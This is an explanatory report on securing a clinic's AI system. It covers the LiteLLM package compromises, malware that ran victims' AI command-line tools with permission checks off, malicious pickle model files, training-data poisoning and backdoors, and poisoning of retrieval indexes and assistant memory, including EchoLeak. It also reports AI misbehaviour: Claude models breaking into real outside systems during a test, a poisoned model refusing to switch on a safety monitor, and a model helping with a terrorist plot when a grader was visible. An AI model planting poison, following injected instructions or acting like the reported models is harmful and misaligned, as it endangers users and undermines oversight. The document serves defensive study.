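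Malware can also use the victim's own AI tools. In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript programs. Eriksen sees no sign that TeamPCP was involved. The security company StepSecurity, in *s1ngularity* (2025), found that the malware looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, started them with their permission checks turned off, and asked them to find files that might hold wallets or secrets. This does involve a hostile prompt, which a well-trained model might refuse. But a refusal would have helped only a little, because the malware also used ordinary code to steal tokens for GitHub and npm, the JavaScript counterpart of PyPI.

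Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers this and three other tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

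### Which defences would have stopped the LiteLLM attack?

The March attack needed several steps to work, and defenders could have broken the chain at more than one of them.

| Defence | Step it would probably have stopped in March |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM pins Trivy to a known file | The malicious scanner enters LiteLLM's pipeline |
| LiteLLM isolates its build jobs | The scanner reads the publishing token |
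| LiteLLM publishes without long-lived tokens | The attackers upload to PyPI with a stolen token |
| Users check signed build provenance | Users install versions that LiteLLM's pipeline didn't build |
| Users pin LiteLLM or delay upgrades | Users install versions that are only minutes old |

**Version pinning**, which means naming the exact version to install, would have worked at both ends of the chain. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, was unaffected in March because its dependencies were pinned. The pin should include a fingerprint of the file, since attackers can sometimes move a version label to different code. On March 19 TeamPCP redirected 76 of the 77 labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code, so a project pinned to one of those labels would have received the malware.

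**Delayed upgrades** would have protected users just as well. PyPI suggests a setting that ignores releases less than three days old, and the malicious LiteLLM versions were available for under three hours. But somebody has to find the malware during the delay. The person who found it in March had installed the new version, and their computer crashed. If everyone had waited three days, researchers who scan new packages would have had to find it, and they might have taken longer.

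**Publishing without long-lived tokens** removes the secret that the attackers stole. Under PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, PyPI verifies which pipeline is trying to publish and gives it a short-lived token. This would have blocked the attackers' upload, which relied on the stolen token. It works best with **isolated builds**, because malware running inside the publishing job might request a new token. Isolation would have kept the scanner out of the publishing job, though the scanner could still have stolen anything in its own environment.

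**Signed build provenance** is a record of which source code and which pipeline produced a file. Users who checked these records would have caught the March uploads, but only if LiteLLM had already been publishing them for its releases. Python's standard installer doesn't normally check them.

LiteLLM adopted most of these measures after March. *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* (Dholakia) lists isolated environments, a separate repository for releases, Trusted Publishing and signed Docker images. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that on October 21 the same pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

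The October attacker targeted the people who controlled the pipeline. In May, someone at LiteLLM had put the master key to an internal system in a public file. The team noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. According to The Vanguard USA's summary of the project's investigation, the attacker used the key on October 10 to obtain a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, then stole tokens from two engineers. Normally, only an account tied to one office laptop could approve a release. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade report, says the team had loosened this rule a few days earlier so that two engineers could ship fixes to customers every day. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

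Isolation and short-lived tokens could do little against someone able to give the pipeline valid commands. The signature was also genuine, but the Docker image's build record named its source as "Berri-AI/litellm". The real name, "BerriAI/litellm", has no hyphen, so a user whose software compared the names exactly could have rejected the image. Either pinning or a three-day delay would again have protected users, since PyPI removed the release in less than two hours, after about 49,000 downloads.

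That makes pinning and delay the best choices for the clinic, which can use both without relying on LiteLLM's staff. But both can also delay security fixes. A developer who responded to the March attack by pinning LiteLLM to 1.82.6, the last clean version before it, would have kept a flaw in the code that checks API keys. LiteLLM (2026) lists that flaw in its security notices for every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. It also warns that attackers with AI agents can work out how to exploit a flaw from the published fix before users have time to upgrade. The clinic should therefore let urgent security fixes skip the waiting period once someone has checked that they are real.

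## Tampered model files and poisoned training data

The clinic's developers also downloaded the open-weight model, which is even harder to inspect than the gateway. A programmer can read a library's code, but nobody can tell what a model will do by reading the billions of numbers in its file.

Such a download can go wrong in three ways. The file may run code on the clinic's server as soon as the server loads it. It may be a different model from the one the clinic meant to download, perhaps because someone uploaded it under a name one letter away from a famous one (typosquatting). Or the weights may contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A check for one of these problems can miss the other two.

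### Files that run code

Many models are distributed in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Some instructions can call almost any Python function, which allows the format to store nearly anything but also allows an attacker to add a call that steals passwords. Python runs that call when it loads the file, before the model has answered any questions. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have publicised this danger since 2011.

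Hugging Face, the company behind the largest model-sharing site, released a safer format called safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file holds only the weights, so loading it reads numbers into memory without running any code from the file. The format doesn't stop someone from storing backdoored weights in the file or uploading it under a misleading name.

Pickle files are still common. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues looked at Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 came only as pickle. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old file beside the new one, and people who adapt a model sometimes add a pickle file of their training settings. The clinic's developers should therefore check every file in the repository, including those they don't expect to need.

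Malicious model files seem to be rare, but estimates vary. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites one scan that found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 on Hugging Face, or about one in 8,400, and another that found 14 among 12,793, or about one in 900. The scans used different detectors on different samples. Neither figure is a full count, because a scan finds only what its detector recognises.

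Kellas and colleagues tested how much detectors miss. They collected 84 malicious pickle models, some real and some made for research, and 252 harmless ones.

| Tool | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan, a scanner | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer, a scanner | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 |

The ModelTracer scanner found the 14 malicious models, and it may have missed others in that sample. Both scanners look for operations on a list of known dangers, so an attacker can look for a dangerous operation that isn't listed. The restricted loader in PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, instead permits only functions on a short approved list. PickleBall, the researchers' own tool, reads a library's source code to work out which functions its models need, and permits those.

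Blocking everything unfamiliar also blocks models that people use. Of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, 219 contained a model that PyTorch's restricted loader would refuse. The makers of flair, a text-processing library, switched the restriction off so that their models would load, which leaves their users dependent on the scanners again.

The restricted loader's perfect score also no longer holds. In July 2026 Pradhan and colleagues presented three new ways to hide code in pickle models. The most successful had a 63% evasion rate across the scanners they tested, and it also got past PyTorch's restricted loader, which they believe no earlier attack had done. Forbidding more functions won't put an end to such attacks. The clinic is safer using safetensors and, if a model exists only as pickle, converting it on a separate machine with no keys or network connection.

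### Names, hashes and signatures

Model signing helps detect model files that have been replaced with something else. The publisher computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit, and signs the hash with a private key. The clinic's server computes the hash again and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If someone swapped the file on the sharing site, the check fails. Such a swap is a real risk because the sharing sites are themselves targets. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

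A typosquatter can also put a valid signature on a file, so the clinic has to know whose signature to expect. If the clinic uses an adapted or compressed copy of a model, the original publisher's signature doesn't help, because changing the weights changes the hash. The clinic then has to trust whoever made the copy.

A signature proves who published a model file but doesn't show that the weights are sound. A company that unknowingly trained on poisoned data would still sign the resulting model. The malicious LiteLLM release in October also had a genuine signature. Provenance records like those for packages could also list the data and code used to build the model, but the clinic would then have to judge whether the data was safe.

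### How outsiders reach training data

Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Years can pass between when a maintainer lists an image and when someone trains on it. If the website's owner lets the domain name lapse during that time, whoever buys it can put a different image at the old address.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, priced this attack for ten datasets. For $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images:

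408,000,000 × 0.0001 = 40,800 images

$60 ÷ 40,800 = about $0.0015 per image

That is nearly seven images for a cent. To test whether so small a share could affect a model, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of the dataset and trained an image model on it. The model put a chosen image in the wrong category in 60% of attempts. Attempts to make a safety filter reject a harmless image succeeded more than 90% of the time.

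At the average price, 1,000 images would cost about $1.50. But a domain buyer can't change the captions, so the attack needs images whose captions already suit it. The researchers budgeted $1,000 for this, which is still very little.

They also bought some of the lapsed domains, returned an error instead of an image to every visitor, and monitored the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They checked two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already poisoned them this way, and found none.

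The other route is to vandalise Wikipedia, which doesn't require owning anything. Wikipedia regularly publishes a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia, and many training sets use it. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if someone vandalises a page just before the snapshot reaches it, the snapshot keeps the bad version even after the live page is fixed. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of English articles were vulnerable, based on how well an attacker could predict the timing and how quickly editors react. Limits on the number of edits and bans on abusive accounts would keep a real attacker well below that figure. Many smaller Wikipedias were more vulnerable, partly because their snapshots are easier to predict.

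Maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, responded by publishing a hash for each image, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download tool. If a user turns the check on, the tool discards any image that has changed since the maintainer listed it, including any that an attacker replaced after buying the domain that hosts it.

Hash checks also reject images that websites have changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing, and such changes are common. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A strict check would have cut the dataset to a third of its size, which gives users a good reason to leave the check off. Three datasets published after the researchers first released their findings had no hashes.

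The researchers proposed that Wikipedia snapshot its pages in random order, or hold each snapshot back for a day to include trusted editors' corrections. With a day's delay, editors would catch 90% of the edits they eventually revert, compared with 50% after five minutes. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness.

Checking hashes doesn't prevent poisoning in text that companies gather from the open web. A matching hash shows only that a page hasn't changed since someone first recorded it, and an attacker's page may have contained poisoned text from the start.

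### Why 250 documents can be enough

Until recently, most researchers described poisoning by the share of the training data that an attacker controls. That made large models look fairly safe, because even a tiny share of their training data is a lot of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

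The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also varied the amount of text for the two smaller sizes and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce nonsense.

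The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict. The writing was already visibly damaged at a rise of 50, and the poisoned models ended with rises of more than 200.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion tokens of training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. If an attacker instead needed to poison a fixed 0.1% of the text, the figure in an earlier study, they would have to plant about 7,000 documents of the same length for the smallest model and about 155,000 for the largest. Somebody with a few websites could write 250 documents in an afternoon, but 155,000 would take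 far more work.

The researchers chose gibberish as the backdoor's output because they could measure it without further training, but it is among the least worrying things a backdoor could produce. They also tested a harmful behaviour by fine-tuning two existing models to comply with dangerous requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the harmless data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. However, this attack requires access to the fine-tuning data, which is much harder to reach than the open web.

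The experiments leave open whether 250 poisoned web pages could make a commercial chatbot help with crimes. The researchers did not put their poisoned models through realistic safety training after the first stage of training, and they call earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive it inconclusive. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. They also didn't test complicated behaviour, such as an agent that takes a harmful action only in certain circumstances, and their largest model was small by today's standards.

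Later work suggests that the figure of 250 doesn't apply to every behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which models become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples. In sets of 6,000 examples, the effect appeared when somewhere between 25% and 75% of the data was bad, which means at least 1,500 bad examples, far more than 250. Because every set was the same size, the experiment can't show whether the number or the share of bad examples made the difference.

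### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

In Souly's experiments, mixing clean data with the poisoned data made little difference. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can make a backdoor much stronger.

In one experiment, researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no words. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, but the copy never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael. When they added to the training data 100,000 ordinary lists, which the model had made for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and 0% of prompts that mentioned other names. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not produce the effect.

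The explanation they propose is that the poisoned lists leave the cause ambiguous. Michael and the number task always appear together, so training can tie the German habit to either one, and it favours the task. Clean lists show the same task without Michael and without the habit, which leaves only the name. Their simple statistical model puts the strength of the backdoor at

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

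Here L is the fraction of the habit that appears when a chat mentions the trigger, n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. The value of q ranges from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poison in everything but the trigger. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% with no clean data or only unrelated clean data, and about 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

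Those values fit the German experiment well, but the researchers picked them for illustration, so the fit doesn't test the theory. The formula also fails to predict that enough poisoned examples can work alone, as about 50,000 did in another model.

The same pattern appeared in an image classifier and, more weakly, in an experiment on harmful behaviour. Developers sometimes train a model on examples of cheating under a prompt that asks for it, hoping that the model will link the cheating to the request and behave well otherwise. After training on such examples alone, a model gave harmful answers to 6.7% of test questions under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean ones under a normal prompt, the rate was 15.7% under the cheating prompt and 4.5% under the normal one. The higher figures come from the worst point in each training run,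 so they are probably on the high side.

These results may conflict less with Souly's than they seem to. Souly and colleagues always trained on plenty of text without the trigger. In their fine-tuning tests, they matched every poisoned example with a dangerous request that lacked the trigger and was refused. The training data therefore probably provided enough contrast from the start, and adding more changed little.

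Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small models and only at the fine-tuning stage, so it isn't known how much of this happens when a company trains a large model from scratch. Even so, a developer who buys or borrows fine-tuning data might test a suspicious batch by training a model on that batch alone, find nothing wrong, and add it to a larger set where the poisoning takes effect. Training the test model on the whole mixture is safer.

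### Data that passes screening

AI companies also screen training data for harmful content, often with another model. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested a screen similar to those Anthropic uses. They told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned, and let it try repeatedly with access to the screen. It succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

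According to Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026), each set had up to 5,000 examples, and the researchers rejected a set if the screen flagged more than 10% of its rows or more than 100 rows, so the limit for a full-sized set was 2%. In each example the assistant gave a proper answer to an innocent request, and the harmful pattern appeared only across thousands of examples. One set was about beekeepers who interfere as little as possible with the hive. The model trained on that set called a safety monitor a thought-surveillance device and said it would not switch the monitor on.

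The test favoured the attacker because Claude had full access to the screen, didn't have to imitate real training data, and faced only one of the company's several defences. An outsider would rarely get to practise against the screen that much, but might not need to if the same fictional themes also get past other companies' screens, and nobody has shown whether they do.

Two studies that involved no attacker had similar results. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) looked at distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model, using a misaligned teacher. The researchers used a judge model to remove the student's bad answers before it learned from them, which cut 15–20% of the samples. The filter made practically no difference to misalignment after training. The three students had misalignment rates of 39.6%, 37.6% and 33.8% with the filter, and 39.3%,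 36.8% and 34.4% without it.

Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced two odd traits of a Gemini model, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model that wrote its fine-tuning data. Removing some small sets of prompts from the training data left the traits in place, but having a different model answer the same prompts eliminated the traits.

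That is a good argument for keeping provenance records of training data. Filters check the content of each example, but these traits depended on where the examples came from. A developer who has recorded which model or contractor produced each example can replace a whole source when a problem turns up, instead of guessing which examples came from it. The records won't reveal the problem in the first place, and they are unreliable if the people who supply them are dishonest.

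### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

The clinic has none of those records, only a file of weights and the ability to ask the model questions. If the trigger is a phrase that nobody would type by accident, ordinary tests will almost certainly miss it. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are 8 quadrillion possible three-token phrases, far too many to try.

Evidence is mixed on whether testers can expose a backdoor with a prompt that is only close to the trigger. In the cheating experiment, a prompt that resembled the trigger produced harmful answers 9.5% of the time, well above the normal rate. But Souly and colleagues found that phrases similar to the trigger mostly had no effect on their poisoned models, which is what an attacker who wants to stay hidden would aim for.

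A developer can instead try to remove the bad behaviour by training the suspect model further on good examples. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested this on a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after being trained on insecure code. After further training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless behaviour, the model passed the standard tests almost perfectly. The extra training had reduced the problem but made what was left harder to find. When the researchers gave the model a system prompt that resembled the original coding data, it again gave harmful answers to two of the eight test questions.

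Anthropic saw something similar in a Claude model that it deliberately trained on flawed, easily cheated tasks. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model refused to help with a terrorist plot when an ordinary user asked, but could be made to comply if the prompt said that a grader would score the answer and the grader was plainly visible. No attacker had planted that trigger. The testers found it because they knew how the model had been trained, which the clinic does not know about its own model.

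*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* calls for research on whether interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can find misbehaviour that tests of its answers miss. Until such methods are reliable, the clinic can't rule out a backdoor in a model that someone else trained. It can reduce the risk by choosing a publisher with a reputation to lose, and limit the damage by giving the model only the tools and records it needs. A backdoored model that can only draft an answer for a nurse to check is much less dangerous than one that can change a prescription.

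## Poisoned documents in retrieval and agent memory

The clinic can delete a poisoned document from its retrieval index as soon as someone notices it, whereas a poisoned model is hard to clean. But planting a document is much easier than poisoning a model. The attacker doesn't have to influence training and can aim at a single question, such as the right dose of a blood thinner for a patient with weak kidneys.

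### How the assistant chooses what to read

Before the nurse asks anything, the application splits each document into chunks, since a 60-page guideline covers far too much to compare with one question. A chunk may be a couple of sentences or a whole page. An embedding model, which turns text into vectors, converts each chunk, and the index stores the results. When the nurse's question arrives, the application converts it too and scores each chunk by how closely its vector points in the same direction as the question's. The usual score is cosine similarity:

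cos(q, d) = (q · d) ÷ (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the chunk's. The dot product, q · d, multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results, while ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are the vectors' lengths. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If q is (3, 4) and d is (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the score is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. A chunk at (4, −3) scores 0, so it counts as unrelated to the question.

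The retriever keeps the k highest-scoring chunks (the top k), where k is often five. Some systems then run a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each chunk and reorders the chunks by relevance. The application then gives the model the question and the chosen chunks. The similarity score measures only whether a chunk is about the right subject, so a false passage about the right drug can outrank a correct one.

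### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retriever must choose it, and it must cause the model to give the attacker's answer. The planted text begins by repeating the target question, so that the retriever scores it highly, and continues with a short false passage, written by another model, that leads to the attacker's answer.

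The researchers also tested each part alone on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. Texts that only repeated the question took all of the top five places but produced the attacker's answer 3% of the time, because they contained no false information. The false passages alone took about half of the places and succeeded 69% of the time. Texts with both parts took 96% of the places and succeeded 97% of the time.

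They targeted 100 questions from each of three datasets and planted five texts per question. These results are for PaLM 2, an older Google model:

| Dataset | Genuine texts in the database | Success without knowing the retriever | Success knowing the retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 94% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 90% |

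The simulated attacker could not read the database or send questions to the model. Using the retriever's parameters to tune the planted text barely helped. The attacker knew the wording of each target question, but the attack still succeeded 79–93% of the time when another model reworded the question before the search. The attack also worked on a database of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

Ordinary testing would probably miss such an attack. When the researchers asked 1,000 other questions, the system retrieved planted texts for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. The clinic's developers could try the assistant on hundreds of drugs and see nothing wrong unless they asked about the blood thinner.

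### What the nurse's assistant would read

Suppose the clinic's index contains at least five genuine passages about the drug, and an attacker adds texts giving a false dose. The similarity scores below are invented. Zou and colleagues measured the success rates on Natural Questions, varying how many of the five retrieved texts were planted.

| Planted texts | Scores of the top five | What the model reads | Measured success |
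|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82, 0.80, 0.77, 0.75, 0.72 | 5 genuine | No attack |
| 1 | 0.91, 0.82, 0.80, 0.77, 0.75 | 1 planted, 4 genuine | 48% |
| 3 | 0.91, 0.90, 0.89, 0.82, 0.80 | 3 planted, 2 genuine | 84% |
| 5 | 0.91, 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87 | 5 planted | 100% |

With five planted texts, the genuine guideline is still in the index but never reaches the model. The percentages come from general-knowledge questions, so they don't estimate the clinic's risk. The assistant can also be wrong without an attack. In the experiments, the system without planted texts answered only 70% of the Natural Questions targets correctly.

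*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer. That seems too strong, because one planted text among five succeeded about half the time. But outnumbering the genuine passages clearly helps, and an attacker who can edit only one paragraph of a public guideline can't outnumber them.

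### One document against newer models

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make one document more persuasive. CorruptRAG, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks*, presents the correct answer as out of date. AuthChain, from *One Shot Dominance* (2025), adds a chain of evidence and signs of authority. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses invented events that seem to have changed the answer and names several institutions that supposedly agree.

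ToxicRAG succeeded 61–91% of the time, but in unusually small databases. For Natural Questions, the researchers indexed 115–127 genuine passages for 100 target questions, or little more than one relevant passage per question. Most of the passages retrieved alongside the planted document in the top five were therefore about something else. A real index might hold several passages that contradict the planted document.

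Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, compared five one-document attacks on eight models. In their own attack, the planted passage names the correct answer and gives a reason to reject it. These are some of the results on Natural Questions:

| Model | Plain false claim (PoisonedRAG) | Claimed update (CorruptRAG) | Denial (DenialRAG) | Direct instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 77% | 89% | 50% |
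| GPT-4o | 33% | 44% | 55% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 82% | 69% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 76% | 44% | 54% |

Newer models weren't reliably safer. GPT-5.5 resisted denials much better than Mistral-7B but accepted claimed updates about as often, and GPT-5.2 was far more likely than the older GPT-4o to follow a planted instruction. Part of the reason may be that developers add retrieved documents so that the model will prefer fresh information to its own memory, and a false update exploits that preference.

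Other tests on recent models gave similar figures. *CamoDocs* (2026) reports average success of 62% on GPT-5.4-mini and 55% on Claude Haiku 4.5, using planted documents that don't repeat the question. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), the success rate ranged from 47% on GPT-5.3 to 93% on Llama 4, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 60%. The test used only 15 scenarios per model, so GPT-5.3 and Claude differ by two scenarios. *Architecture Matters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that Claude-based systems resist poisoning markedly better than others.

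Many of these rates are probably too high because of how researchers score the answers. The DenialRAG experiments counted a success whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) planted one text per question for a small Llama model and scored its 100 answers in two ways. The false answer appeared in 60 responses, but a judge model classified only 35 of them as endorsing it.

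When Zou and colleagues checked some of their answers by hand, they found a smaller gap, with the success rate for GPT-4 falling from 97% to 92%. With five planted texts, the model usually had no genuine passage left to draw on.

### Reranking and larger collections

Many experiments also use a simpler retrieval system than companies do. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, added chunking and a reranker, and PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions with GPT-4o fell from 88% to 13%. One reason is that chunking can separate the repeated question from the false answer. The chunk with the question then contains nothing false, and the chunk with the answer may not score highly enough to be retrieved. Rerankers also favour passages that answer the question clearly by themselves.

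These tests used short chunks of 128–512 characters. A planted text of about 40 words would often be split across two 128-character chunks, but would fit inside one of the 100-word passages that Zou and colleagues used for Wikipedia. Chunking should therefore protect systems with longer chunks less well.

Nie and colleagues then designed an attack for this kind of system, in which each piece of the planted document makes sense on its own and is written to score well with a reranker. It succeeded 92% of the time in the same test, but its main version requires the attacker to have models similar to the victim's retriever and reranker, which is more than PoisonedRAG requires. The older success rates are doubtful for systems that use a reranker, but a reranker won't stop a capable attacker who expects one.

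The evidence on whether larger databases are harder to poison is mixed. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) mentions a reproduction of PoisonedRAG in which the attack succeeded less often as the database grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. Yet the original attack worked in databases of millions of documents. Success probably depends on how many genuine passages compete for the same question, and a larger database doesn't always contain more of them.

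The style of the collection matters too. In three attempts in *Semantic Chameleon*, the retriever never returned planted texts written for a different collection. Once adapted to the collection, the texts ranked first or second all three times. An attacker who has seen the clinic's documents would therefore have an advantage over one who hasn't.

### False facts, hidden instructions and refusals

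A planted text can harm the clinic by stating a false dose, which the assistant repeats with a citation. It can also contain an instruction, such as to recommend a particular brand or send a patient's record somewhere. Or it can make the assistant refuse to answer, which *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) calls jamming.

These differences affect which defences can work. A filter can look for text that gives orders, but it would miss a false dose, which is worded like a true one. Jamming can exploit sensible caution. The model in the PoisonedRAG experiments was instructed to say "I don't know" if it couldn't find the answer in the documents, so a planted text could trigger that reply by making the evidence look missing or contradictory. Jamming is usually less dangerous than a false dose because a nurse who gets no answer can look elsewhere.

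Hidden instructions are more serious when an assistant can read private data. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a worker's emails and files. The security group Aim Labs showed that a stranger could steal data from Copilot by sending one email, even if the recipient didn't click on anything.

*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study by Reddy and Gujral, traces how the attack got past several safeguards. Microsoft had a classifier to catch instructions planted in outside content, but the email looked harmless enough to pass. The instructions led Copilot to put private data into a web address. Copilot normally removed suspicious links, but it missed this one because it was written in a less common format. The browser then contacted the address automatically to load an image, so nobody had to click. The browser's restrictions should have blocked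 the request, but they allowed it because it went through a trusted Microsoft Teams address.

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said no attacker had accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI*. EchoLeak shows that such an attack was possible in a widely used product, but there is no sign that criminals used it.

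Willison (2025) sees EchoLeak as an example of the "lethal trifecta", a pattern in which a system can access private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out. The clinic's assistant would fit the pattern if it could read patient records, search public web pages and display images from any website.

### Websites that write to an assistant's memory

An instruction does more lasting damage if it gets into the assistant's stored memory, because it can affect later conversations. Suppose a web page gets the clinic's assistant to save a note calling a certain drug company the most reliable source. The assistant may favour that company for months, even after the page is gone. The note can also affect a wider range of questions than a planted document, which affects only questions that match it. If several nurses share the memory, the note can affect all of them.

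Companies have tried to poison the memory of AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that websites were adding "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the user's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page and covertly tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one of the companies sold security products.

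Microsoft compares the practice to search engine poisoning, in which websites manipulate their ranking in search results. Free tools made the practice easy, including CiteMET, a package whose sellers promised to improve a site's chances of being cited in AI answers. The prompt engineer behind CiteMET said the word "remember" was never meant to be coercive (de Wet, 2026, *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild could swing enterprise cloud*). But a user who clicks a button for a summary hasn't agreed to let the company influence later answers.

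Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The report is good evidence that ordinary businesses are willing to manipulate AI answers, but it gives little idea of how many answers they have changed.

An agent can look up its notes in much the same way as it searches for documents, so experiments on document search give some idea of what a poisoned note could do. When Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on an agent that searched in several steps, the attack's success rate fell to 72%, 58% and 52% on the three datasets, from over 90% in the simpler system. These tests didn't measure how long a poisoned note lasts or how many later sessions it affects.

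*Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) tested AI agents that search write-ups for help with computer security challenges. A single false write-up could turn up in the search and change what an agent did. When the attack failed, it was often because the agent had read the false claim and rejected it. Agents were better at rejecting false claims when they had evidence that could disprove them. This is worrying for agent memory, because an agent can test a claim about software by running the software, but it may have no way to check a note about the user's preferences.

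### Who may write, and which sources count

All of these attacks on retrieval require the attacker to get text into the index. To make that harder, the clinic can index a short list of guideline publishers instead of the open web, and have a pharmacist approve changes to any page about doses. It can also record who added each passage, so that developers who find one planted text can remove everything else from the same source. An attacker who steals a key to the document store could still get past these checks.

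Reviewing every document isn't practical when an assistant searches the web or reads incoming email, but the application can rank sources. For questions about doses, for example, it can give the official guideline priority over a blog. The ranking should depend on where the application got the document, not on claims in its text, because AuthChain and ToxicRAG both use invented support from authorities.

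Source ranking has been tested less than filtering. None of the defences that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed both keeps a trust score for each source and provides a clear way to correct it. Ranking also doesn't help if someone edits a page on a trusted site.

### Filtering what the retriever returns

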